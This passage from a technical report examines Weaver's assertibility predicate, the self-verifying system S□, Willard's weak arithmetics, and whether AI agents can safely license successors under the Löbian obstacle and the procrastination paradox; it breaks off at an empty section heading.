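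Readers had objected to an earlier argument of this kind, saying that ordinary rules of logic are just as circular. The rule "from A, infer A or B" is an example, since a proof of A may already have used that rule. Weaver replies by replacing "proof" with a nonsense word, "wixle". Whatever a wixle is, anyone who has a wixle of A has a wixle of at least one of A and B. Release fails this test because a wixle of "there is a wixle of A" ensures that there is a wixle of A only if wixles are reliable.

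Weaver does accept a weaker form of release as a rule: once you have actually proved □A, infer A. This requires confidence only in the proof just given. It resembles Parikh's rule for formal provability, which likewise applies only to statements already proved. (In his later papers, Weaver limits even this rule to particular settings.)

### A sentence that denies its own assertibility

The natural test for these principles is the sentence that threatened the informal notion of proof. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible", so that L ↔ ¬□L.

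1. Suppose L. Then ¬□L, because that is what L says.
2. By capture, L also implies □L.
3. These contradict each other, so ¬L.
4. By capture again, □¬L.

We cannot conclude that L is assertible from the fact that it is false. L means that L is not assertible, so ¬L is equivalent only to ¬¬□L, and intuitionistic logic does not allow us to remove the two negations.

The other is to argue that since ¬L is assertible, L is not. But ¬L is short for "if L, then 0 = 1", so the fifth axiom turns □¬L into

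□L → □(0 = 1)

To conclude that L is not assertible, we would need □L → 0 = 1, but we have only □L → □(0 = 1).

Adding release fills this gap and produces a contradiction. Release gives □L → L. We have already proved ¬L, so ¬□L follows. But ¬□L is L, so we have proved both L and ¬L.

Release leads to a contradiction even without capture. Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, derives it from release and little else. By release, □L implies L, and L implies ¬□L. So □L implies its own negation, which proves ¬□L, and therefore L. Having proved L, we can surely say that L is assertible, which contradicts ¬□L. This last step needs only the rule that whatever we have proved is assertible, not the implication A → □A.

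Excluded middle does a different kind of damage. Suppose we add "□L or ¬□L" to the axioms.

- If □L, then since □¬L as well, the second axiom gives □(L ∧ ¬L), and so □(0 = 1).
- If ¬□L, then L. This contradicts ¬L, so 0 = 1, and by capture □(0 = 1).

Either way, 0 = 1 is assertible. The system need not be inconsistent, because without release we cannot infer 0 = 1 from its assertibility. But everything follows from 0 = 1, so by the fifth axiom every sentence is assertible, and an agent would learn nothing from a proof that a given sentence is assertible.

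Without release or excluded middle, the system comes uncomfortably close to the same result. It proves ¬¬□L, and also that □L implies □(0 = 1), so it proves

¬¬□(0 = 1)

Assuming that 0 = 1 is not assertible leads to a contradiction. A classical reader will infer that 0 = 1 *is* assertible. Weaver infers only that we cannot rule this out, and says that this is why he does not adopt release as an implication. He admits that the verdict on L is "not a happy conclusion". But a system with these axioms need not prove □(0 = 1), and Weaver proves that if the theory he starts with is sound, the system he builds from them does not.

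The same reasoning handles Russell's paradox. *Reasoning about constructive concepts* (Weaver 2011) defines R as the concept of a concept that provably does not fall under itself. If R does not fall under itself, a contradiction follows. If R does fall under itself, it follows only that a contradiction is provable, which is not itself a contradiction.

### From S to S□

Weaver now adds □ to an ordinary theory. Let S be any theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA and whose axioms a program can list. The new system, S□, has the same language plus the symbol □. Its main axioms are:

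- the axioms of S, including excluded middle for every sentence of arithmetic
- the axioms of intuitionistic logic and the principle of induction, for all formulas of the larger language
- the five axioms for □, and capture.

Weaver chooses the logical axioms so that S□ needs only one rule of inference, modus ponens: from A and "if A, then B", infer B.

For any particular main axiom A, S□ can already prove that A is assertible, because it has A as an axiom and capture gives A → □A. But there are infinitely many main axioms, and a finite proof can apply capture to only finitely many of them. The agent in the case of reflectively coherent trust had a similar difficulty, since it could prove each instance of a statement but not the general claim. Weaver's remedy is to add the general claim as one further axiom, the jump axiom:

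(∀g)(Ax(g) → □(g))

Here Ax(g) is the arithmetical formula "g is the code of a main axiom", so the jump axiom states that every main axiom is assertible. The jump axiom is not a main axiom, so it does not state that it is itself assertible.

### Every theorem is assertible

Theorem 3.1 of *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* is that S□ proves its own assertible soundness:

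(∀g)(Prov_S□(g) → □(g))

That is, every theorem of S□ is assertible. The proof takes place inside S□.

1. Every main axiom is assertible, by the jump axiom.
2. The jump axiom is assertible too. It is a single sentence, and S□ has it as an axiom, so capture applies to it directly.
3. Modus ponens preserves assertibility. If A and "if A, then B" are both assertible, then by the fifth axiom so is B.
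4. Now take any proof in S□ and go through it line by line. Each line is either an axiom or follows by modus ponens from earlier lines. So if all the earlier lines are assertible, this one is as well.
5. By induction every line is assertible, including the last, which is the theorem.

Step 5 uses induction on a statement that contains □, so S□ needs induction for the larger language and not just for arithmetic.

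Weaver's version of modus ponens complicates the third step because it also works under "for every n". It allows "for every n, B(n)" to be inferred from "for every n, A(n)" and "for every n, if A(n), then B(n)". If these premises are assertible, the fourth axiom makes A(n) and "if A(n), then B(n)" assertible for each n. The fifth axiom then makes each B(n) assertible, and the fourth axiom, used in the other direction, makes "for every n, B(n)" assertible. The theorem therefore depends on the fourth axiom, which Weaver justified with infinitely long proofs.

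The same axiom implies that the consistency of S□ is assertible. The argument starts from Feferman's observation, which ruled out reflectively coherent systems. Let A(g) be the statement "g is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S□".

1. S□ proves "for every g, S□ proves A(g)", which is Feferman's observation.
2. By assertible soundness, A(g) is assertible for every g.
3. By the fourth axiom, "for every g, A(g)" is assertible. This sentence states that S□ is consistent.

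With "provable" in place of "assertible", the third step would be reflective coherence, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system would be inconsistent.

### Why this does not violate Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem applies to S□, as it does to any system that contains PA, so S□ proves "if S□ proves A, then A" only when it already proves A. For every sentence A, S□ proves the weaker statement "if S□ proves A, then □A". If an engineer reasons in S□ and their program reports a proof that the ship is safe, the engineer can conclude that the ship's safety is assertible, but would need release to conclude that the ship is safe.

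The engineer cannot recover release from the other axioms either. Löb's proof used the diagonal lemma and the three provability conditions, and □ satisfies all three. By capture, S□ proves □A whenever it proves A, and it also proves □A → □□A. The fifth axiom supplies the third condition. The proof therefore still works with □ in place of Prov, so S□ proves □A → A only when it proves A. If S□ is consistent, it cannot even prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which is the statement that 0 = 1 is not assertible.

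The weaker statement does have one formal advantage. The soundness schema is an infinite family of statements, one for each A, whereas S□ can express its assertible soundness in a single sentence because □ is a predicate that applies to code numbers. That sentence contains an implication, so an agent can use it even when it has only assumed that S□ proves A, which Parikh's rule does not allow.

Weaver's earlier systems included the rule that infers A from a proof of □A. Adding this rule to S□ would give a stronger system that could infer "S□ is consistent" from "the consistency of S□ is assertible". Gödel's theorem allows this, because the stronger system would be proving the consistency of S□, not its own. But the stronger system's theorem about its own soundness would be weaker. If a proof of A used the rule once, the system could conclude only □□A, and each further use would add another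 box. Weaver leaves the rule out of S□ so that one box is enough for every theorem.

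## Checking what the assertion of soundness guarantees

Before building a ship because S□ proves that its safety is assertible, an engineer needs to know what else S□ proves assertible. If S□ proved the same about dangerous ships, the engineer would have learned nothing from the proof about whether this ship is safe.

### Everything might be assertible

None of the axioms for □ implies that any sentence is *not* assertible. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* points out, any model of S becomes a model of S□ if we let □ be true of everything. The five axioms, capture and the jump axiom all hold on this reading, since each is either an implication with a true conclusion or an equivalence with two true sides. Induction for the larger language also holds, because "□(n)" is then equivalent to "n = n".

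This gives a quick proof that S□ is consistent if S is. It also shows that assertible soundness guarantees little by itself. "Every theorem is assertible" is true on this reading only because every sentence is assertible, including 0 = 1. To rely on □, the engineer needs to know which sentences S□ does *not* prove assertible.

### What S□ never proves if S is sound

Weaver's Theorem 3.2 supplies this. Suppose that S is sound and that A is a false sentence of arithmetic. Then S□ does not prove A, □A, □□A, or A preceded by any other finite number of boxes. (Weaver includes the longer strings because a proof of □□A also expresses trust in A.)

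If S□ proves □A, and A is a sentence of arithmetic, then A is true. "The ship will never blow up" is such a sentence if a computer can simulate the ship. An engineer who knows that S is sound can therefore rely on a proof in S□ that the ship's safety is assertible.

The proof of the theorem builds a growing series of sets, F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, of sentences judged false:

- A false equation between numbers is in every set.
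- F₀ contains no sentence of the form □A. After that, □A is in Fᵢ if A is in Fᵢ₋₁.
- "A and B" is in Fᵢ if A or B is, and "A or B" is in Fᵢ if both are. "For every n, A(n)" is in Fᵢ if at least one instance is, and "for some n, A(n)" if all of them are.
- "If A, then B" enters at the first stage where B is in the set and A is not. It then stays in.

For sentences without □, these are the ordinary rules for being false, so F₀ contains every false sentence of arithmetic, and none of the sets contains a true one. F₀ is defined as if every sentence were assertible, and each later set corrects this for one more level of nested □. For example, 0 = 1 is in F₀, □(0 = 1) enters at F₁, □□(0 = 1) enters at F₂, and so on.

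It remains to show that no theorem of S□ ever enters. Three of the checks show how this works:

- **The axioms of S.** These are true because S is sound, so they never enter.
- **Capture.** "If A, then □A" could enter only if some Fᵢ contained □A but not A. But □A is in Fᵢ only if A was already in Fᵢ₋₁, and no sentence ever leaves.
- **Modus ponens.** Suppose that B is in some Fᵢ. If A is not in Fᵢ, then "if A, then B" is. So B cannot enter unless one of the two premises does.

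The remaining checks are similar. If A is a false arithmetical sentence, then A is in F₀, □A is in F₁ and □□A is in F₂, so none of them can be a theorem.

The same sets show what goes wrong with the principles that Weaver leaves out. The instance of release "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" is in F₀, because 0 = 1 is in F₀ and □(0 = 1) is not. For the sentence L, which denies its own assertibility, ¬□L is in F₀ for the same reason. L is equivalent to ¬□L, so L is also in F₀, which puts □L in F₁. Both halves of "□L or ¬□L" are then in F₁, so this instance of excluded middle is too.

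The method cannot show that the axioms describe assertibility correctly. In *The semantic conception of proof*, Weaver used an earlier version of the method for a simpler system. He noted that the argument would work equally well with a stronger axiom that lets one infer □(A → B) from □A → □B, although he saw no clear justification for that axiom.

### The guarantee comes from outside

S□ cannot prove Theorem 3.2 about itself. If S□ could prove that it never proves □(0 = 1), it could also prove that it never proves 0 = 1, since by capture a proof of 0 = 1 leads to a proof of □(0 = 1). S□ would then be inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Arithmetic cannot even define F₀, because it could then define truth for its own sentences.

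The designer must therefore reason in a stronger system and already believe that S is sound. Weaver expects that proving a version of the theorem with ZFC in place of S would require assuming that inaccessible cardinals exist, the same assumption that supported the ladder of theories.

Someone who believes that S is sound already knows that a ship is safe if S proves it is. The box lets them extend this trust to proofs in S□ itself and use it in the middle of an argument, but it cannot supply the initial trust in S.

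### A consistent system that asserts a contradiction

To see what happens without that trust, let S be PA + "PA is inconsistent". S is consistent if PA is, but unsound.

1. S□ proves "PA proves 0 = 1", because S has this as an axiom.
2. S□ can also prove that every theorem of PA is a theorem of S□. So it proves "S□ proves 0 = 1".
3. By assertible soundness, S□ proves □(0 = 1).
4. Everything follows from 0 = 1, so by the fifth axiom S□ proves □A for every sentence A.

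S□ is nevertheless consistent, because S is. Theorem 3.1 applies to this system as to any other, so the system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. Such proofs are therefore no evidence that a system is sound.

An agent that acts on a proof of □A in this system is worse off than one that acts only on a proof of A. The Π₁ theorems of a consistent system that contains PA are true, so an agent that built a ship only after proving that the ship will never blow up would never build a dangerous one, even in this unsound system. An agent that only had to prove that the ship's safety is assertible would build any ship. For goals such as "never destroy the world", acting on □A therefore requires S to be more than consistent.

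The theories in Herreshoff's chain are consistent but prove that ZF is inconsistent. If S is one of them, S□ proves that the inconsistency of ZF is assertible, and Theorem 3.2 does not rule this out.

Weaver developed the theory further in his book *Truth and Assertibility* (World Scientific, 2015), which *Monatshefte für Mathematik* reviewed in 2018. A more technical response, *On sequents of Σ formulas* (2017), adapts his notion of assertibility by defining it relative to a particular theory and keeping capture only for a restricted class of sentences, the Σ sentences. The first change makes explicit that the value of "A is assertible" depends on the theory behind it. The paper also notes that a formal proof establishes its conclusion only if one also accepts some principle that such proofs are valid.

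### From □A back to A

Theorem 3.2 lets a designer infer A from a proof of □A when S is sound and A is arithmetical. Weaver has become more cautious about letting a reasoner inside the system make the same inference.

In 2013 Weaver still defended the rule that infers A from a proof of □A, although he left it out of S□ to keep the soundness theorem simple. He argued that anyone who accepts a system without the rule can go on to accept proofs that use it once, then twice, and so on.

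If S is sound, including the rule would have been safe. Whenever A is in one of the sets, □A is in the next, so if □A never enters, neither does A. But if S is PA + "PA is inconsistent", the rule would turn □(0 = 1) into 0 = 1 and make the system inconsistent. A disadvantage of omitting the rule is that a fault it would have exposed as a contradiction can remain hidden in a statement of the form □A.

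In *Truth and meaningfulness* (July 2025), Weaver allows the rule only in special settings, where a proof of □A provides a proof of A. He also holds that we have no right to assert even "if 0 = 1 is assertible, then 0 = 1". He argues that a rationally compelling proof that 0 = 1 would be outrageous but not impossible. Mathematicians keep adopting stronger axioms, and nothing outside mathematics guarantees that these will remain consistent.

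Weaver's October 2025 paper adds that the rule, taken as a general principle, is circular in the same way as release. The paper's formal system includes the rule, but Weaver calls its use "cosmetic" because a few narrower rules could replace it.

This position is hard to reconcile with describing assertibility as "perfect rational justification", since it is difficult to see how a falsehood could be perfectly justified. It fits better with the 2025 papers, which describe a sentence as assertible if we are rationally compelled to affirm it. We might be compelled to affirm something false if we had been compelled to accept inconsistent axioms.

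An agent that acts on □A therefore has no general way to infer that A is true. Since S□ proves ¬¬□(0 = 1), the agent also cannot consistently rule out that every sentence is assertible, in which case it would be free to do anything. The agent's actions may still be safe, but only the designer can explain why.

Weaver's later doubts do not weaken the designer's argument, because they concern axioms that people may adopt in the future, and Theorem 3.2 concerns a fixed system S. The doubts do matter if the agent is also free to adopt new axioms, because the theorem's guarantee then holds only as long as every axiom the agent has added to S is true.

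### Proving consistency by giving up arithmetic

Weaver's system S□ keeps all of arithmetic but proves only that its own consistency is *assertible*. The computer scientist Dan Willard designed systems that state and prove their own consistency without any special predicate, but they lack part of ordinary arithmetic.

These systems prove their own consistency simply by having it as an axiom. The axiom states that no one can derive 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one. Adding a self-referential axiom of this kind to PA makes PA inconsistent, and Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, notes that it has the same effect on most systems. The axiom is harmless only in a system too weak to carry out Gödel's argument.

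Willard weakens his systems by limiting the rates of growth they can prove. A typical one can express "x times y is z" but cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard 2020) explains why this helps. Starting from 2, n doublings give a number with about n binary digits, while n squarings give one with about 2ⁿ. Gödel's argument uses a number that encodes its own definition. After n doublings, the number is too short to encode a description of the n steps that produced it, but after n squarings it is easily long enough.

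The method of proof matters too. In a semantic tableau, one assumes that the desired conclusion is false and breaks this assumption into cases until each ends in a contradiction. This method yields the same theorems as ordinary proofs with modus ponens, but its proofs can be much longer. Which kind of consistency a system can prove depends on how much arithmetic it gives up:

| The system proves that numbers always have | It can prove that no contradiction follows by |
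|---|---|
| successors, sums and products | neither method |
| successors and sums | tableau proofs, in some systems |
| none of these | ordinary proofs, in some systems |

The negative results behind this table apply to natural systems of each kind. Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it proves that every number has a successor.

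The systems still prove versions of all the Π₁ theorems of PA, so an agent using them would keep PA's theorems about what will never happen. Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, concedes that the systems cannot give short proofs that enormous numbers exist, but argues that practical problems do not require numbers with more digits than the universe has atoms.

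But an agent that relies on other agents' proofs needs more than consistency. According to *Self-verifying axiom systems, the incompleteness theorem and related reflection principles* (Willard 2001), the systems it studies cannot prove their own soundness schema, only an approximation to it. So "the system proves that the ship is safe" does not in general imply that the ship is safe, though in S□ it at least implies that the ship's safety is assertible.

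Trust in Willard's systems also has to come from outside them. His 2020 paper starts with an existing system and builds a new one that keeps its Π₁ theorems. The new system is guaranteed to be consistent if the original system's axioms are true. The axiom asserting the new system's consistency is not evidence that it is consistent, since one can add such an axiom to any system, including systems that become inconsistent as a result.

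Excluded middle causes trouble for Willard as well as for Weaver, though for a different reason. Tableau proofs can already prove every instance of "A or not A". But if these instances become axioms that a proof can use at any point, joining a proof of A to a proof of "if A, then B" gives a proof of B about as long as the two together. This restores the effect of modus ponens, and the system that asserts its own consistency becomes inconsistent. The original axioms imply no new theorems, but some proofs from them are now short enough for Gödel's argument to work.

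Willard contrasts his approach with one by Sergei Artemov that gives up no arithmetic. PA is the union of a growing series of weaker systems, and PA proves for each system separately that it does not lead to 0 = 1. Any actual proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, so it belongs to one of the weaker systems. But PA cannot combine these infinitely many theorems into the single statement that PA is consistent. S□ can combine them using the fourth axiom for □, but this shows only that the consistency of PA is assertible.

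## Acting and delegating on assertible statements

An engineer who reasons in S□ can prove that a ship's safety is assertible, but still needs permission to act on that proof. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* grants it with the box rule:

Whenever a sentence A licenses an action, □A licenses it too.

The rule also applies to its own results. If □A licenses an action, then so does □□A, and so does A with any other finite number of boxes in front of it.

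The earlier rule, which let an agent act on a proof of "S proves A", had the same form but handled only two of the four cases. The box does better because its axioms let the agent derive □A from more complicated premises.

### The four cases

Suppose the agent and its assistant both reason in S□. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the agent knows that A is provable. The agent then infers □A by assertible soundness, and the box rule permits it to act without checking the proof line by line, which settles the problem of naturalistic trust.

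The same step is enough for reflective trust. The sentence K has no proof in S shorter than a googolplex symbols, but there is a short proof that K is provable. S□ therefore has a short proof of □K, and an engineer who knows that the ship is safe if K is true can build the ship.

In the case of reflectively coherent trust, the agent has proved that every instance of a statement is provable. Assertible soundness makes every instance assertible, and the fourth axiom for □ then combines the instances:

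(∀n)Prov(A(n)) → (∀n)□A(n) → □(∀n)A(n)

Goodstein's theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero, shows how much this adds. Let S be PA. PA proves that, for each starting number, it can prove that the sequence reaches zero, so PA□ proves that the theorem is assertible. PA□ does not prove the theorem itself, because PA does not, and PA□ has no theorems of pure arithmetic that PA lacks, since any model of PA becomes a model of PA□ if □ is true of everything. The agent can therefore act on Goodstein's theorem without being able to prove it.

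For disjunctive trust, the agent starts from "A, or A is provable" and takes three steps:

1. By assertible soundness, A or □A.
2. By capture, A implies □A, so □A or □A.
3. So □A.

The engineer with the autopilot can now launch without finding out whether S is consistent. If S is consistent, the ship is safe. If S is inconsistent, S proves that the ship is safe, because an inconsistent system proves every statement.

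If S is sound and A is a sentence of arithmetic, Theorem 3.2 guarantees that A is true in all four cases.

### Does the rule license too much?

The proposal to delete "S proves" from sentences failed on this theorem of PA:

If PA proves "PA is consistent", then PA proves 0 = 1.

The box rule would be just as bad if it let an agent act on this theorem as though it were "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1". Weaver gives two reasons why the rule does not allow this.

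Assertible soundness lets the agent infer "assertible" from "provable", but not the reverse. The agent can therefore weaken the theorem's conclusion from "PA proves 0 = 1" to □(0 = 1). To weaken the condition in the same way, it would have to show that if the consistency of PA is assertible, then PA proves it. This is false if PA is consistent, because S□ proves that the consistency of PA is assertible, but PA does not prove its own consistency.

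Weaver's other reason is that □(A → B) cannot be inferred from □A → □B. The fifth axiom allows the reverse inference, but no axiom allows this one. A method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B is not itself a proof of "if A, then B".

This example, though, depends entirely on the first reason, because "PA is consistent" is a sentence of arithmetic and S□ keeps excluded middle for those. Whenever A is a sentence of arithmetic, □A → □B implies □(A → B).

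- If A is true, then □A by capture, so □B. Since B implies "if A, then B", this conditional is assertible as well.
- If A is false, then "if A, then B" holds trivially, and by capture it is assertible.

Weaver's conclusion still holds. "If PA is consistent, then 0 = 1" is a false sentence of arithmetic, so if S is sound, Theorem 3.2 implies that S□ does not prove the sentence assertible.

### Why delegation is harder

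In all four cases, the agent decides about a single action based on a single sentence. An agent that delegates a task to a second agent must instead approve in advance every judgment the second agent might make. A machine that rewrites its own source code faces the same requirement.

The box rule nearly achieves this. If agent 2 acts only on proofs that its action achieves the goal, agent 1 can conclude that the goal is assertible. But agent 2 also follows the box rule, so it may have acted on a proof with any number of boxes. Assertible soundness adds one more box to whatever agent 2 proved. Agent 1 therefore learns only that the goal holds under some unspecified number of boxes, which the box rule does not accept as grounds for acting.

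As a cautious option, Weaver suggests letting agent 2 prove theorems but not act, while agent 1 decides what to do with each theorem. This turns delegation back into naturalistic trust, which the box rule already handles. For a machine that modifies itself, the restriction could specify which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

The restriction is limiting because agent 1 has to be present for every action. It also does not cover an agent that waits, since waiting leaves the action to the agent's later self. If the designer forbids waiting too, the agent presses the button at once, as the ZFC agent does.

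### Nine boxes, then eight

In the interview with MIRI, Weaver describes how agents can delegate actions if they count boxes. Let B be the sentence "the ship won't blow up", and write □⁹B for B with nine boxes in front of it. An agent that accepts □B as good enough has little reason to refuse □□B, so suppose that the first agent accepts anything up to □⁹B. It can build a successor that accepts at most □⁸B, on these grounds:

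1. The successor will act only if it proves □⁸B.
2. If it proves □⁸B, then □⁸B is provable.
3. By assertible soundness, whatever is provable is assertible. So □⁹B, which is good enough for the first agent.

The successor can build an agent that accepts at most □⁷B, and so on. The ninth delegation produces an agent that accepts only B, with no boxes, and that agent cannot use the argument again.

This chain ends, as the ladder of theories does, but all its agents reason in S□, so they lose no theorems along the way. Only the standard for acting becomes stricter as the number of boxes falls, which is a much smaller loss than losing mathematical strength. By capture, □⁷B implies □⁸B, so an agent that accepts eight boxes also accepts seven.

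### An infinite supply of boxes

To make the chain endless, Weaver starts it with an infinite number of boxes. He takes a base system S that can express "agent 1 takes action n" and "the goal is achieved" (abbreviated G below), and adds infinitely many new symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with an axiom for each i:

κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1

Each κ is thus one less than the κ before it. Weaver calls the result S\*. Adding □ to it, with the axioms used for S□, gives S\*□. All the agents reason in this one system. Agent i may take an action if it proves:

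If I take this action, then □^κᵢ G

where □^κᵢ stands for κᵢ boxes in a row.

κ₁ has to be larger than every ordinary number. If κ₁ were 7, then κ₈ would be 0, and the next axiom would require 0 to be one more than some number. Starting from a larger ordinary number would only delay this contradiction. S\* is still consistent if S is, because any finite set of the new axioms holds when κ₁ is a large enough ordinary number. By the compactness theorem, all the axioms can then hold together, as in the argument for the infinite number c in the nonstandard models of PA.

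To justify agent 1 activating agent 2, Weaver assumes agent 1 can prove that agent 2, once activated, will take some action. If agent 2 has no crude method to fall back on, the designer can count an exhaustive search that finds nothing as an acceptable outcome. Weaver also assumes agent 1 can prove that agent 2 acts only when it has a license. He assumes without proof that versions of Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 hold for S\*□.

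Agent 1 then reasons in S\*□ as follows.

1. If I activate agent 2, it will take some action n, and S\*□ proves "if agent 2 takes action n, then □^κ₂ G".
2. By assertible soundness, the quoted sentence is assertible.
3. Agent 2 does take action n. By capture, this is assertible too.
4. By the fifth axiom, the conclusion of the quoted sentence is assertible. So □(□^κ₂ G).
5. That is κ₂ + 1 boxes, and κ₂ + 1 = κ₁. So if I activate agent 2, then □^κ₁ G.

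Line 5 is agent 1's license to activate agent 2. Agent 2 can get a license to activate agent 3 in the same way, and so on without end.

Line 2 plays the role that the soundness schema played in the original argument for approving a successor. Using assertible soundness adds one box, which agent 1 can accept because its standard allows one more box than agent 2's.

Weaver argues that the agents' standards are effectively equivalent, even though later agents seem to face stricter ones, because none of the κᵢ has a definite value. Replacing κ with κ + 1 throughout turns each agent into its predecessor without changing what it can prove. He suggests thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number".

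An agent inside the scheme has roughly the same intuition. *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a related design in which κ is infinite but the agents treat it as an ordinary finite number. They therefore expect the chain of successors to end eventually, although it never does. The post calls this view of κ a delusion and attributes the same problem to Weaver's agents.

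Weaver himself notes that these licenses do not obey the box rule, under which an agent that accepts κ₂ boxes should also accept κ₂ + 1, κ₂ + 2 and so on. If agent 2 did that, agent 1 would again not know how many boxes to allow for. Weaver suggests numbering the boxes with the infinite numbers of set theory, so that a single license would cover all these cases, but does not work this out. The LessWrong post tried a similar extension for its own design, but its author later found an error in the proof. The argument has to subtract 1 from κ, but some infinite numbers, such as ω, have no number immediately before them.

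### The button

Fallenstein and Soares say that any good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not reintroduce the procrastination paradox. Weaver does not test his proposals on the paradox's button example, so the analysis below is original to this report.

The plain box rule avoids the procrastination paradox. Under this rule, the suggester-verifier agent may wait if the suggester proves in S□, under any finite number of boxes, that waiting is at least as good as pressing. If the suggester had such a proof, every version of the agent would wait, the button would never be pressed, and waiting would be worth nothing. S□ would then have proved a false sentence of arithmetic under finitely many boxes, which Theorem 3.2 rules out if S is sound. So the suggester has no such proof, and the agent presses the button.

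The nine-box chain also passes. The first nine agents may each delegate the task to the next, but the tenth has no box left and must press the button, so the first nine were right to expect it to be pressed.

For the infinite chain, let agent i have two options, to press the button or to activate agent i + 1. It activates the next agent if it has found a license to do so, and otherwise it presses. G is the sentence "some agent presses". Agent 1 can now argue in S\*□:

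1. If I activate agent 2, it will either press or activate agent 3.
2. If it presses, then G. Capture adds a box as often as we like, so □^κ₁ G.
3. If it activates agent 3, it has a license. S\*□ therefore proves "if agent 2 activates agent 3, then □^κ₂ G". By Weaver's derivation, □^κ₁ G.
4. Either way, □^κ₁ G.

This is a license to activate agent 2. The same few lines, with the numbers changed, license agent 2 to activate agent 3, and every later agent to activate the next. They all do so, and nobody presses. (Each agent also has a license to press, and one that preferred pressing would do no harm. But nothing in the scheme tells it to prefer that.)

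Line 3 has the same fault as the original argument for postponing, since no license in the series rests on an actual press.

G is therefore false, although S\*□ proves it under κ₁ boxes. All the agents' proofs follow one template, so S\*□ can also prove that every agent hands the task on, and hence that G is false. By capture, S\*□ also proves "G is false" under κ₁ boxes. Together, the two results give 0 = 1 under κ₁ boxes, and therefore every other sentence too. A license with κ₁ boxes thus gives no information about whether the goal will be achieved.

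Theorem 3.2 does not exclude this, even if a version of the theorem holds for S\*□. The theorem covers only ordinary numbers of boxes, and κ₁ is larger than any of them. In the proof, each box in front of 0 = 1 delays the sentence's appearance by one set in the series F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. With κ₁ boxes, the sentence would not appear until a set numbered κ₁, and the series contains no such set.

### A contradiction under a single box

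The assumption that a version of Theorem 3.2 holds for S\*□ is false. The new axioms cause the problem, and the argument does not involve any agents.

1. For every number m, S\*□ proves "κ₁ is at least m". The proof applies the first m of the new axioms in turn. This recipe is so simple that S\*□ can itself prove that it works for every m.
2. By assertible soundness, "κ₁ is at least m" is assertible for every m.
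3. By the fourth axiom, "for every m, κ₁ is at least m" is assertible.
4. But κ₁ + 1 is also a number, so the sentence in line 3 implies that κ₁ is at least κ₁ + 1, and therefore that 0 = 1.
5. By capture and the fifth axiom, □(0 = 1).

Everything follows from 0 = 1, so S\*□ proves that every sentence is assertible. In particular, for any goal G, it proves □(□^κ₂ G), which is □^κ₁ G. Agent 1 is therefore licensed to take any action open to it, and so are all the other agents. They are in the same position as an agent that follows the box rule in a system built on PA + "PA is inconsistent".

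The versions of Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 that Weaver assumes thus contradict each other. The first gives assertible soundness, which leads to □(0 = 1), and the second rules out □(0 = 1).

Theorem 3.2 does not carry over, which is easy to miss because S\* itself proves no false sentence of arithmetic if S is sound. A proof in S\* uses only finitely many of the new axioms, and any finite number of them can be true of ordinary numbers. But no ordinary numbers satisfy all the new axioms at once. The jump axiom states that *all* the main axioms are assertible, including the infinitely many about the κᵢ, and the fourth axiom then lets S\*□ assert infinitely many of their consequences together. The inference in lines 2 and 3, which Weaver used to solve the case of reflectively coherent trust, therefore makes his infinite chain fail.

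Several repairs suggest themselves, each with a cost.

- **Keep only finitely many of the new axioms.** These can be true of ordinary numbers, so the proof of Theorem 3.2 works again. The chain then ends after finitely many delegations, as it did with nine boxes.
- **Leave the new axioms out of the jump axiom.** S\*□ can still use capture to prove that any particular one of them is assertible, but the argument above stops at line 2. Weaver's derivation stops too, because agent 2's proofs may use any of the new axioms and agent 1 can no longer vouch for all of them.
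- **Drop the half of the fourth axiom that combines instances.** This blocks line 3, but it also gives up the solution to reflectively coherent trust. Weaver's proof of assertible soundness would need changing as well, since it uses that half of the axiom.

Dividing the axioms among the agents more carefully might keep the chain infinite without making everything assertible, but it would not get the button pressed. If every agent has a license to activate the next, and presses only when it lacks one, then no agent presses, whichever system the licenses come from.

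In the comments on the LessWrong post, a reader asked for a demonstration with the goal "press the button some day" and with pressing as the default. The author conceded that the post's design is vulnerable to the procrastination paradox, but argued that the problem disappears for any goal whose failure would show up after finitely many steps. This allows "never destroy the world" but excludes the button goal. The author did not regard the restriction as severe. It is much like the limit to Π₁ goals in Fallenstein's chain of sound theories.

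Restricting the goal in this way cannot fix Weaver's infinite chain, because □(0 = 1) follows from the axioms whatever the goal is, and so an agent in the chain would be allowed to destroy the world.

### Weaver's own assessment

Weaver did not present the infinite chain as a full solution. He described Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two infinite chains as clever but nonstandard in flavour, and said the same of his own formal system. He thought the problem of delegated action, as posed, was unlikely to have a standard solution.

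By the time of the interview, the procrastination theorem that Yudkowsky wrote up had made that suspicion precise. The theorem does not apply directly to Weaver's agents, because they all use one system and conclude only that a successor's theorems are assertible, not that they are true. The reasoning behind the theorem still applies, as the button example shows, because agent 1 needs only the weaker conclusion to hand on the task.

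When asked which line of work looked promising, Weaver said that of the approaches then available, including his own, he preferred parametric polymorphism, which he credited to Fallenstein. That approach has no axiom that forces κ to be infinite, so the contradiction about κ₁ cannot arise, and the agent presses the button.

Weaver added that "something essential is missing from our current problem description" and that researchers should look for ways to change the description as well as ways to solve the problem.

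## Does the trouble come from equating an agent with a formal system?

Weaver did not say what he thought the problem description was missing. One possibility is that it goes wrong at the start by assuming that an agent's reasoning is a formal system. People think about their own reasoning every day without trouble from Löb's theorem, so perhaps the paradoxes show only that a fixed list of axioms is a poor model of a reasoner. Weaver's writing on rational agents supports only part of this diagnosis.

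### What Weaver wrote about rational actors

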